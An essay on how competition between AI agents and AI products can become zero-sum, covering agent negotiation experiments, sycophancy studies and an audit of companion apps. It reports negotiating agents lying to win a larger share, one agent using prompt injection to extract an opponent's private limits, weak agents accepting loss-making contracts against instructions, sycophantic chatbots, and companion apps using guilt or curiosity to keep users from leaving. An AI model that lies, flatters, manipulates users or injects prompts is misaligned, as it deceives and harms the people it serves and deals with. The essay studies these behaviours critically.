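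Suppose a student wants to buy a used bicycle from a neighbour. A bike shop has offered the neighbour $40 for it, and the student could buy an equally good one elsewhere for $70. These prices are their walk-away points, beyond which each would do better to leave. Negotiation teachers call the alternative that sets such a point a BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Any price between $40 and $70 suits them both, and the $30 difference is the gain they can divide between them.

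Value claiming means taking a larger share of that gain. If the price is $60 instead of $50, the neighbour gets $10 more and the student $10 less. Value creation means enlarging the gain. The neighbour owns a van and could deliver the bicycle at a cost of $5, and delivery would be worth $20 to the student, so including it adds $15 to the gain.

| Outcome | Neighbour's gain | Student's gain | Total |
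|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 without delivery | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| $60 without delivery | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| $67 with delivery | $22 | $23 | $45 |
| $75 without delivery | $35 | −$5 | $30 |

Both do better at $67 with delivery than in either of the two deals above it, but they can reach that deal only if someone mentions the van. They can also destroy value, by walking away over the last $5 or by haggling until the lost afternoon outweighs what they gain from the deal. In the last row, the student makes a different mistake by accepting a deal past the walk-away point. The total is still $30, but the student would have been better off buying elsewhere.

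In the simple model of positional competition, *a* is the benefit of a trait by itself and *b* is the benefit of a lead over rivals. Thinking to ask about delivery is a skill that counts mostly toward *a*, because it is useful whoever is on the other side. Skill at talking the price up by $10 counts toward *b*, because the advantage lasts only until the other side has an equally good agent.

### Project Deal

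Anthropic's Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, is the best-known test of what happens when people send agents of different quality into the same market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agents should behave. Each participant had a budget of $100, and the agents then advertised and haggled on Slack.

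Anthropic ran four markets in parallel, but participants exchanged goods based on the deals from only one, the real market. Every agent ran on Opus 4.5 in the real market and one other, while about half ran on the weaker Haiku 4.5 in the remaining two. The real market produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

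The same buyer paid $65 for one employee's broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. Opus had asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

Those are the striking cases. The average effects were the $2.68 that Opus added to a seller's price and the $2.45 that it saved a buyer. Adding the two together gives the change in price from a deal in which both sides have Haiku:

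| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | $0 | −$2.45 |
| **Seller has Opus** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

When both sides upgrade, the price moves by only $0.23, far too little to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in the two estimates. The buyer's upgrade cancels more than 90% of what the seller would gain by upgrading alone. If an upgrade cost $1 per deal, the seller would still come out $1.68 ahead by upgrading, whatever the buyer did, and the buyer would come out $1.45 ahead, whatever the seller did. But after both had upgraded, the seller would be $0.77 worse off than at the start and the buyer $1.23 worse off. Judged by price alone, a stronger model only shifts value from one side to the other, so together the two sides lose the $2 they spend on upgrades.

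This sum assumes that the two effects are additive. Anthropic's statistical model also assumes this, so Anthropic did not test whether Opus loses its entire advantage against another Opus. Anthropic did not randomly assign which agents made deals with each other, and it warns that the figures may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. These could be new gains, if Opus found buyers for things that would otherwise have gone unsold, or they could be deals that others would have made if Opus hadn't made them first.

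The totals give a hint. About 35 people in each mixed market had Haiku. If two extra deals each would have come at nobody's expense, giving all 35 of them Opus would have added at least 36 deals, even if they had traded only with each other. The all-Opus markets should then have been clearly busier than the mixed ones. But the four markets had 782 deals between them, an average of about 196, and the real market, which was all-Opus, had 186. For the all-Opus markets to have averaged 36 more deals than the mixed ones, the second all-Opus market would have needed about 241. A gap of 55 between two markets with the same set-up is possible, but it would be surprising. Opus probably took at least some of its extra deals from Haiku. (Even a captured deal creates some value if the item ends up with somebody who wants it more, and the number of deals can't show that.)

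The people who lost out mostly didn't notice. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When the survey asked them to rank the results, seventeen preferred their Opus results and eleven preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could compare the results of all four markets, but a real customer would see only one and would have even less chance of finding out that a better agent could have saved $2.45.

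Users who can't see that they are losing may not start an arms race by themselves, but a developer can run the same comparison and advertise the result. In the study, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like this.

### Ruthless agents and warm ones

Anyone can easily tell an agent to be aggressive, so everybody would do it if it worked. In Project Deal, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on prices. Aggressive sellers' items were only 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could well be due to chance.

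In September 2026, Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to swap with the others. The employees also ranked ten books so that the researchers could score what each agent obtained. The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

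*AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article (Colliander, 2026), describes an experiment with 201 employees. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its score by six times that amount.

凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how some of the cooperative agents deliberately took a book their user had ranked lower so that every agent could get something. The 0.02 therefore looks like value claiming, because it is roughly what a user lost by having a cooperative agent, and someone else may have gained at least as much from that cooperation.

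The agents' main weakness was that they didn't know their users very well. Given two books, an agent could tell which one its user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know, and much less because of how they traded. Like finding out about the van, learning what a user wants creates value, and it remains worth doing when everyone else's agent does it too.

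In a much larger experiment, Michelle Vaccaro, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, and her colleagues held an international competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with each other 182,812 times, over matters such as job and rental contracts. Warm, empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold, ruthless ones, Colliander reports, citing MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers did the work. Dominance, meaning forceful insistence on one's own terms, helped agents claim value.

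These results can be reconciled because warmth is a manner, whereas the considerate agents in Project Swap had a different goal. An agent can be friendly, ask what the other side needs and still refuse to give up a dollar. Friendliness creates value if it keeps the other side talking until the two find a deal that suits both, or stops the other side from leaving in annoyance. Dominance only shifts the price in one side's favor, so two dominant agents can't both benefit from it.

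The competition also casts doubt on the idea that instructions hardly matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that the competition identified the strategy in the prompt as a central driver of results. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its Project Deal and work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. "Negotiate hard" may be too vague an instruction for an agent to act on.

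### Lying for a larger share

Project Deal measured prices, which show little about whether the agents missed better deals. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 negotiations between AI agents, using role-playing exercises from business-school negotiation courses. Each side in these exercises has a private scoring sheet and a private walk-away point, so the researchers could calculate how much of the possible joint gain the two sides found and how they split it.

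In an exercise about a job offer with several terms to settle, pairs of MBA students found 87.4% of the possible gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 found 96.0%, two of Claude Opus 4.5 found 80.0%, and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash found 75.4%. The researchers then gave the agents a tool that made them track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. With the tool, Opus rose to 90.3% and Gemini to 86.0%, and no model did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5's result hardly changed, because it had little left to find.

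GPT-5 was also good at taking value. When it haggled with trained students over only the price of a property, it got 60.3% of the gain. In a second job-offer exercise, for which the students had just been coached, they got 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. Because buyers of GPT-5 get both abilities together, a rule or agreement that held back the model to limit its ability to take value would also lose its ability to enlarge what is shared.

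AI judges that weren't told which model they were reading put the lie rate at 11.3% for Grok 4, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share of the gain, about 1.9 percentage points more for each standard deviation in the gap. The judges also scored each agent's reputation, meaning how its conduct would look to others. Agents that scored higher than their opponents tended to win a smaller share, about 1.8 points less for each standard deviation of advantage.

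These effects are small. For the bicycle, 1.9% of $30 is 57 cents. They are also only correlations. Grok 4 did well with comparatively few lies, so a good negotiator doesn't need to lie much. But the effects are in the direction a pessimist would expect. The agents in these exercises had no future dealings to protect, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt them. It might hurt them a lot in a market where the same businesses deal with each other every month.

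An agent's gain from lying depends on how much more it lies than the other side, so by this estimate neither claims any extra value if both lie equally. Lying may also destroy value. If the student's agent has learned that neighbours' agents invent rival offers, it has no reason to believe that the bike shop's $40 offer is real, even though it is. It may hold out for $35 until the neighbour gives up on the deal.

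Models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23.3% in exercises with several issues to 50.4% in those with only a price to negotiate, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss falls back on claims nobody can check about costs, deadlines and other quotes. If so, giving agents more issues to negotiate could both reduce lying and increase the joint gain.

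### Agreements that come late

Companies already negotiate this way. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu tested agents on a simplified version of this task in 9,840 negotiations. A supplier that makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a shop that resells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

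The agents nearly always reached a deal (98.9%), and the deals captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. But the agents took about three rounds to agree, while ideally rational negotiators would have needed an average of 1.25. To see how much this delay could matter, the researchers told each agent how quickly its profit would shrink. With a patience of 0.9, each further round takes away 10% of the remaining profit, and with a patience of 0.4 it takes away 60%. Under these conditions, delay alone destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible joint profit.

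That range is a stress test, as Liang and Xu point out, not a forecast. A round between two AI agents takes seconds, so the delay costs a company almost nothing. The losses become realistic if a manager has to approve each offer or if the goods are perishable.

The study included a stronger, a middling and a weaker model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

| Models | Joint profit captured, ignoring delay | Average rounds | Joint profit captured, counting delay | Loss-making contracts accepted |
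|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middling | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The strongest models create the most value when there is no penalty for delay. They seem to do this by going back and forth until they find a better contract. When delay is penalized as heavily as in the stress test, the extra rounds erase their entire advantage over the weakest models.

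The last column matters most for anyone with a cheap agent. In nearly a fifth of their negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that left one side worse off than having no deal, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PieArena, earlier studied agents that buy and sell for consumers. Anthropic describes their conclusions about model size as similar to its own, and Liang and Xu cite them for a warning that erratic behaviour by agents can cause financial losses. A shopper whose agent pays $75 for the student's bicycle has mostly handed money to the seller. But if the shopper could have bought the same thing elsewhere for less than the seller's other offer, the trade also destroys value.

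So the first upgrade, from an agent that makes blunders to one that doesn't, is worth more than a slightly better price. It protects the user even if every other agent is competent, and others lose only money they would have gained from the agent's mistakes. A simple program that checks every contract for a loss before the agent signs might achieve much of this without a better model.

Beyond that point, a stronger model reliably wins a larger share only when compared with others from the same company. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against an unchanged seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But when companies' strongest models sold to those of other companies, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gain, while Google's kept 48%. Project Deal compared two Claude models, which may be why the advantage seemed to depend only on strength. A company that wants a larger share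 may do better to change suppliers than to pay for a stronger model from the same one.

The setting that did most to decide how the agents split the gain was patience, which accounted for 90% of the differences that the experiment could explain. A model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 shows why. A and B take turns to propose how to split a gain of 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value of A's share by *δ*_A and of B's by *δ*_B. Whoever proposes needs to offer the other side only as much as it could get by refusing and making the next proposal itself. If A gets *x* when A proposes, and B gets *y* when B proposes, then

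1 − *x* = *δ*_B·*y*

1 − *y* = *δ*_A·*x*

Solving these gives

*x* = (1 − *δ*_B)/(1 − *δ*_A·*δ*_B)

If both have a patience of 0.4, each gets half, averaged over who proposes first. If A's patience rises to 0.9, A gets 94% when A proposes first and 84% when B does. If B's patience then also rises to 0.9, each again averages half.

A person's patience in a negotiation depends on their circumstances, since someone who needs money by Friday can't choose to wait, but an AI agent's patience is partly set by its prompt. Liang and Xu point out that a company can tell its agent to bargain as if delay hardly mattered, however much delay would actually hurt the company. This makes patience a nearly perfect positional trait, because strengthening it takes no effort and claims a lot of value, but the advantage cancels out once the other side does the same.

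In Rubinstein's model, the two sides agree at once however patient they are, so it would be harmless for many companies to tell their agents to hold out. But the AI agents' talks lasted an average of 3.39 rounds when both sides had a patience of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. If many companies told such agents to hold out, they might all end up with the same shares as before and take longer to agree.

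It may not go this far, for two reasons. In the experiment, each agent was told how patient the other was, whereas an agent in a real negotiation could suspect a bluff. The best patience setting also varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling, so more patience didn't always help.

### How hard may a consumer's agent bargain?

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers get the most for a client while respecting a fair outcome. It cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the report, the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user and how wary it should be of the other side's agent. Possible uses include haggling over a purchase,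 settling a dispute with customer service and asking for a higher salary.

Lawyers are a natural model because they have had to be loyal to a client while respecting limits on what they may do to everyone else. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But the official comment on the rule says that estimates of price or value, and what a client would accept as a settlement, ordinarily don't count as such facts. A lawyer for the student could therefore say that the student will go no higher than $50 when the true limit is $70, but could not invent another neighbour with a cheaper bicycle.

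An AI agent that followed this rule would give up many of the unverifiable stories that Zhu and colleagues think explain the lying over prices. Its user would then do slightly worse against an agent that kept telling them, and the user never agreed to accept a worse deal to protect the other side. This is the main argument for hard bargaining. A buyer's agent that goes easy on a car dealer gives the buyer's money to the dealer without making the world fairer.

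The argument is strong against generosity but weaker against honesty. Conceding $10 to the dealer costs the buyer $10. Refusing to lie seems to lose the buyer very little, if the 1.9 points in PieArena are a fair guide. A buyer's agent that other agents believe might recover that loss by closing deals more easily.

A developer's interests also differ from those of any single user. In Project Deal, every extra dollar that Opus got for one employee came from another employee, and Anthropic's agents represented both. A company whose agents often negotiate with each other helps its customers as a group by making the agents better at finding deals that benefit both sides, but not by making them all better at claiming a larger share. A company that sells agents only to buyers doesn't have this reason to limit how good they are at claiming.

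Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. Such a document would settle some disputes between users and their agents, such as whether the agent had permission to spend $75. It would do less for the other party in the negotiation, since a user could sign a mandate to be ruthless.

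Checking back with the user would also prevent some blunders. But it turns a negotiation that takes seconds into one that takes hours or days, long enough for the losses from delay in Liang and Xu's stress test to start to occur in practice. An agent could avoid most of this delay by asking for approval only once, at the end, or only when a deal comes close to the walk-away point.

The Financial Times's source said that Anthropic wants its agents to be sceptical but not paranoid. Vaccaro's competition shows why they need some scepticism. One agent tried to get private information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message in the hope that the model reading it will obey them. An agent that reveals its user's walk-away point has lost the negotiation, because the other side can offer $1 more than that and wait. At best, prompt injection claims value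 for the agent that uses it. It also destroys value, because every agent then needs defences and has a reason to distrust honest messages, and an agent that is too suspicious will turn down good deals.

Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with other professions. An American stockbroker has to look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass a licensing examination. AI agents might need something similar, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A test of understanding fits the evidence well, because the agents in Project Swap lost more through not understanding their users than through trading badly. An examination in negotiating skill could easily make things worse if developers competed to top a ranking that rewarded agents for taking a larger share.

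Most people dealing with a lawyer or stockbroker can also recognise that they are facing a professional. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that capable models could provide expert bargaining to people who could never afford it, or widen the gap if mainly the rich have the best models.

Others in the debate worry more about how businesses will treat agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed Zach Shefska, chief executive of CarEdge, which sells car buyers an AI service that negotiates with dealers. Shefska doesn't think the law should force every business to negotiate with every agent, and he accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent really represents a customer. But he argues that a dealer that gives written prices to human shoppers should need a compelling reason to withhold them from an authorised agent.

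Shefska has a commercial interest in this view, but it has some merit. A dealer negotiates every day, while most people buy a car once in several years, so the buyer's agent mainly removes the dealer's existing advantage. That still moves money from the dealer to the buyer. The agent also lets the buyer compare many more offers, which helps match people with cars they want and puts pressure on dealers to charge less.

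Agents may soon have to identify themselves to businesses. Shefska mentions a planned protocol from the companies Sierra and Meta that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. This would make fraud harder, but it would also let a business treat agents differently, for example by starting at a higher price because it expects them to haggle. Customers with agents would then pay for the agent and still get roughly the same deal as before, while anyone who accepted the first price would pay more. Shefska expects competition to prevent this, because a dealer that gives agents accurate quotes will win customers from one that doesn't. That seems likely where there are many dealers, but much less likely in a town with only one.

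## Engagement: competition for a fixed amount of attention

A buyer whose agent bargains badly loses money to the seller. But when companies compete for people's attention, the users may lose the most. If two apps each take up half an hour of someone's evening, both companies benefit, even if the user would rather have gone to bed.

Persuasion and bargaining come to an end, whereas a company that earns money from engagement does better if its users keep going indefinitely. A shop, for example, has no reason to keep a shopper talking once she has bought her kettle.

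### How competition can make apps worse

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows when competition can make companies treat customers worse. Competition normally forces companies to treat them better, because unhappy customers leave. In the paper's model, several free apps earn money from each minute a user spends on them. Each app's owner chooses how addictive to make it. The user sees these choices, decides which apps to join and then divides her time among them.

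Making an app more addictive here means lowering the benefit the user gets from any given amount of time on it while raising the benefit of one more minute. She would therefore rather join a less addictive app, but once she has joined both kinds, she spends more time on the more addictive one. Habit could cause this, because a user whom an app has accustomed to frequent visits may need several minutes on it just to stop feeling that she is missing something.

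The following example uses formulas from one of Ichihashi and Kim's illustrations, with units added to make it easier to read. A user who spends *m* minutes a day on an app gets

100 × (1 − e^(−(*m* − *D*)/100)) points

where *D* is the app's addictiveness, in minutes. She gets nothing from the first *D* minutes except relief from the habit. Each minute also costs her 0.5 points, because she could have spent it on something else, and she has 60 minutes a day for apps.

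If she has two apps and neither is addictive, she spends 30 minutes on each and her net benefit is 21.8 points. If one company then raises *D* to 7, she divides her hour so that the last minute on each app is worth the same, spending 33.5 minutes on the addictive app and 26.5 on the other. Her net benefit falls to 16.6 points, but she keeps both apps because she would get only 15.1 from using the non-addictive one alone.

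The other company can win its minutes back by doing the same. Both apps end up with a *D* of about 7, the level at which she is indifferent between keeping both and dropping one. Each company gets 30 minutes of her time, as before, and she is left with 11.2 points.

| | Addictiveness | Price of each app | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two free apps, if neither were addictive | 0 minutes | 0 | 21.8 points |
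| One free app with no competitor | 0 minutes | 0 | 15.1 points |
| Two free apps in competition | 7 minutes | 0 | 11.2 points |
| Two apps that charge a fixed price | 0 minutes | 6.7 points | 8.4 points |

A company with no competitor would leave its app unaddictive, because it already gets the user's whole hour. When a rival arrives, both companies make their apps addictive to compete for that hour, which leaves the user worse off even with two apps to choose from. Addictiveness is purely positional for the companies, so their contest is zero-sum and the user bears all of the loss. If addictive features also cost money to build, the companies can lose too, and they might earn more by jointly limiting those features.

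This result depends on time being scarce. If the user had 100 minutes to spare, a single company could get much more of her time by making its app addictive. It would raise *D* to about 31 minutes, leaving her no gain from using the app. Two competing companies would raise it only to about 16 minutes and leave her with 7.2 points, because she could drop either app and use the other. Competition therefore protects users when they have spare time for apps to take, but harms them when apps can grow only by taking time from each other.

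A legal limit of 60 minutes would raise such a user's benefit from 7.2 points to 11.2, because both companies would make their apps less addictive. But if she alone limited herself to 60 minutes, the apps would stay as they were, and she would get at most 5.4 points, by using only one of them. Ichihashi and Kim conclude that people won't adopt such limits voluntarily, even if everyone would gain from adopting them together.

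Charging a fixed price removes the reason to make an app addictive, since the company earns nothing from extra minutes. However, the user has to pay, and in the example she ends up with only 8.4 points. Addictive apps compete more fiercely in one respect, because a user who drops one gains a lot from spending the extra time on the other, so each company has to offer her more to keep her.

The model fits some AI products better than others. It assumes that people can use several apps at once. If they could join only one, two competing companies would have to make their apps completely unaddictive to be chosen. Someone who relies on a single assistant is closer to this case than someone who moves between several companion apps. The model also assumes that users know how addictive an app is before they join, which seems optimistic. It covers only features that harm users. Ichihashi and Kim show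 that if companies instead compete through features that raise both an app's quality and the time people spend on it, competition improves the app.

Their model has the apps compete on equal terms, but a company may also have to respond when its competitors change their apps. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Instagram's competitors start to show more addictive content, and Instagram's most profitable response is to make its own content more addictive too.

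### Apps that people wish nobody used

People may use a product heavily because others use it, yet wish that it didn't exist. A product that people feel pressure to use in this way is called a collective trap, or product market trap. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to test for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students.

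The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, give it up. Some students could receive real offers based on their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

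| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average user would lose $55 by leaving TikTok while others stayed, but gain $24 if everyone left. Being left out is therefore $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus. Most of the $55 reflects avoiding a loss that TikTok itself causes, so a company that looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that TikTok was worth a lot to its users.

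Non-users suffer that loss without getting anything in return. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for the others to stop. The researchers also asked users who wished an app didn't exist why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave.

The number of trapped users is less certain. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end. College students also live unusually close to the people whose posts they would miss. But only 5% wished for a world without Maps, so the students weren't simply hostile to apps.

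A collective trap resembles a positional good in that one person's use harms others, and everyone may gain from joint restraint. But a positional good becomes more valuable to its owner when other people have less of it, as a big house becomes more impressive if the neighbours' houses shrink. TikTok becomes less valuable to its users if their friends leave, as the fall from $55 to $39 shows. People use it to avoid being left out, whereas they buy a positional good at least partly to be ahead.

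Bursztyn and colleagues did not study chatbots, and most chatbots probably resemble Maps more than TikTok in this respect. Someone who skips a chatbot for an evening doesn't miss posts from friends. If chatbots hold people's attention longer than is good for them, the cause is more likely how the chatbots interact with each user.

### How a flattering update passed its tests

User ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, and a live test didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI has also explained why its other checks didn't stop the release.

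The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The ratings were reasonable to use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but a thumbs-up can mean either that an answer was good or that it was pleasant to read.

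The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's published model guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The live test compared users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product, none of which showed whether the new version gave people good advice.

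By the Sunday after the release, the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage until it could restore the old version. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when live tests look good.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week, so even a few days of the more flattering version could affect many people. Still, the quick reversal suggests that people will object if a company makes its chatbot much more flattering. A smaller change might have lasted, because it would have passed the same tests and fewer people would have noticed.

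### How much flattery people want

Flattery can spread through a market only if it attracts users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like being flattered, even though they don't generally ask to be misled. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model. Half used a model that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and half used one that agreed less readily.

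After eight exchanges, people who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work, participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

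Some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation. If a chatbot takes a user's side and the user therefore doesn't apologise, a friend or partner also loses, and the company's ratings don't include that person's opinion. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, and people might well have apologised later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, while people with the neutral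 AI rated theirs at 5.70.

The difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But it suggests a harm that users would find hard to trace to the chatbot. The analysis suggests that people became less satisfied because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. A separate test with 1,099 people found no sign that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made them put more blame on the other person in a conflict.

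Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to value its objectivity.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide good evidence that the race to flatter users has a limit, even though companies seem to have to flatter or lose customers. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, predicting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided with no help, after a chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

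People found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. They clearly preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, by 5.6 points.

These findings are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann started from an AI that already offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, and then increased that bias. People may like some flattery but not an unlimited amount. If so, competition would push companies only as far as the level users like best. That level may also depend on the topic, since people probably want more sympathy when they discuss a breakup than when they choose an investment.

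Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard questions about users' decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no sign that this imbalance had grown since 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a race in which each company keeps trying to flatter users more than its rivals do. However, the comparison used only each model's first reply, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation or draws on a chatbot's memory of its user.

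The ordinary AI also seems to have helped people despite its bias. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. People became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic AI removed almost all of the convergence, though it didn't make people's choices more extreme than having no AI did.

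The comparison with no AI matters for judging the market as a whole. A biased adviser can be better than none, but the present level of flattery may not be the best one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI made people's choices converge more when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments.

People can also learn to discount flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, perhaps because they knew what to expect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users try to get rid of flattery altogether but feel that the available settings make the model less intelligent. Many of them believe that companies build in sycophancy to keep people using the product. Their suspicion suggests that obvious flattery can reduce trust in a company, though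 it isn't evidence of what companies intend.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend, partner or fictional character, so holding attention is nearly the whole product. Users often treat the AI as a person and say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens after users say goodbye.

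The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, it said goodbye, for example by saying it was time to log off, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
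| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose beyond profit. Its result shows that an AI companion can let people leave. The other five apps' rates differ so much that competition evidently doesn't force every company to the same level, though the audit can't show whether the companies chose these replies or training produced them. Advertising doesn't explain the differences well either. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and showed advertisements at the time, but Chai also showed them and had the lowest rate of the five.

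To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once by pressing a button.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
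| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five replies delayed people. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the delay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. For example, one person whom the AI had tried to restrain offered to come back after eight in the evening.

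An extra minute or so does little harm. Strangers in a paid study may react differently from people who have talked to the same companion for months. Regular users might learn to ignore the trick or find it harder to refuse. The people who use these apps most may also meet it most often. In real conversations with AI companions and an older chatbot, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 12% to 23% of conversations overall, but in more than half of some of the longest ones.

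In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive replies provoked these reactions most strongly. That should discourage companies from having an AI pretend to grab people, but it gives them less reason to avoid the hint about one more thing, which held people longest and drew a negative reaction from only 4% of those who answered it. A company that tested different farewells and kept whichever prolonged conversations without provoking complaints would probably arrive at something like this hint.

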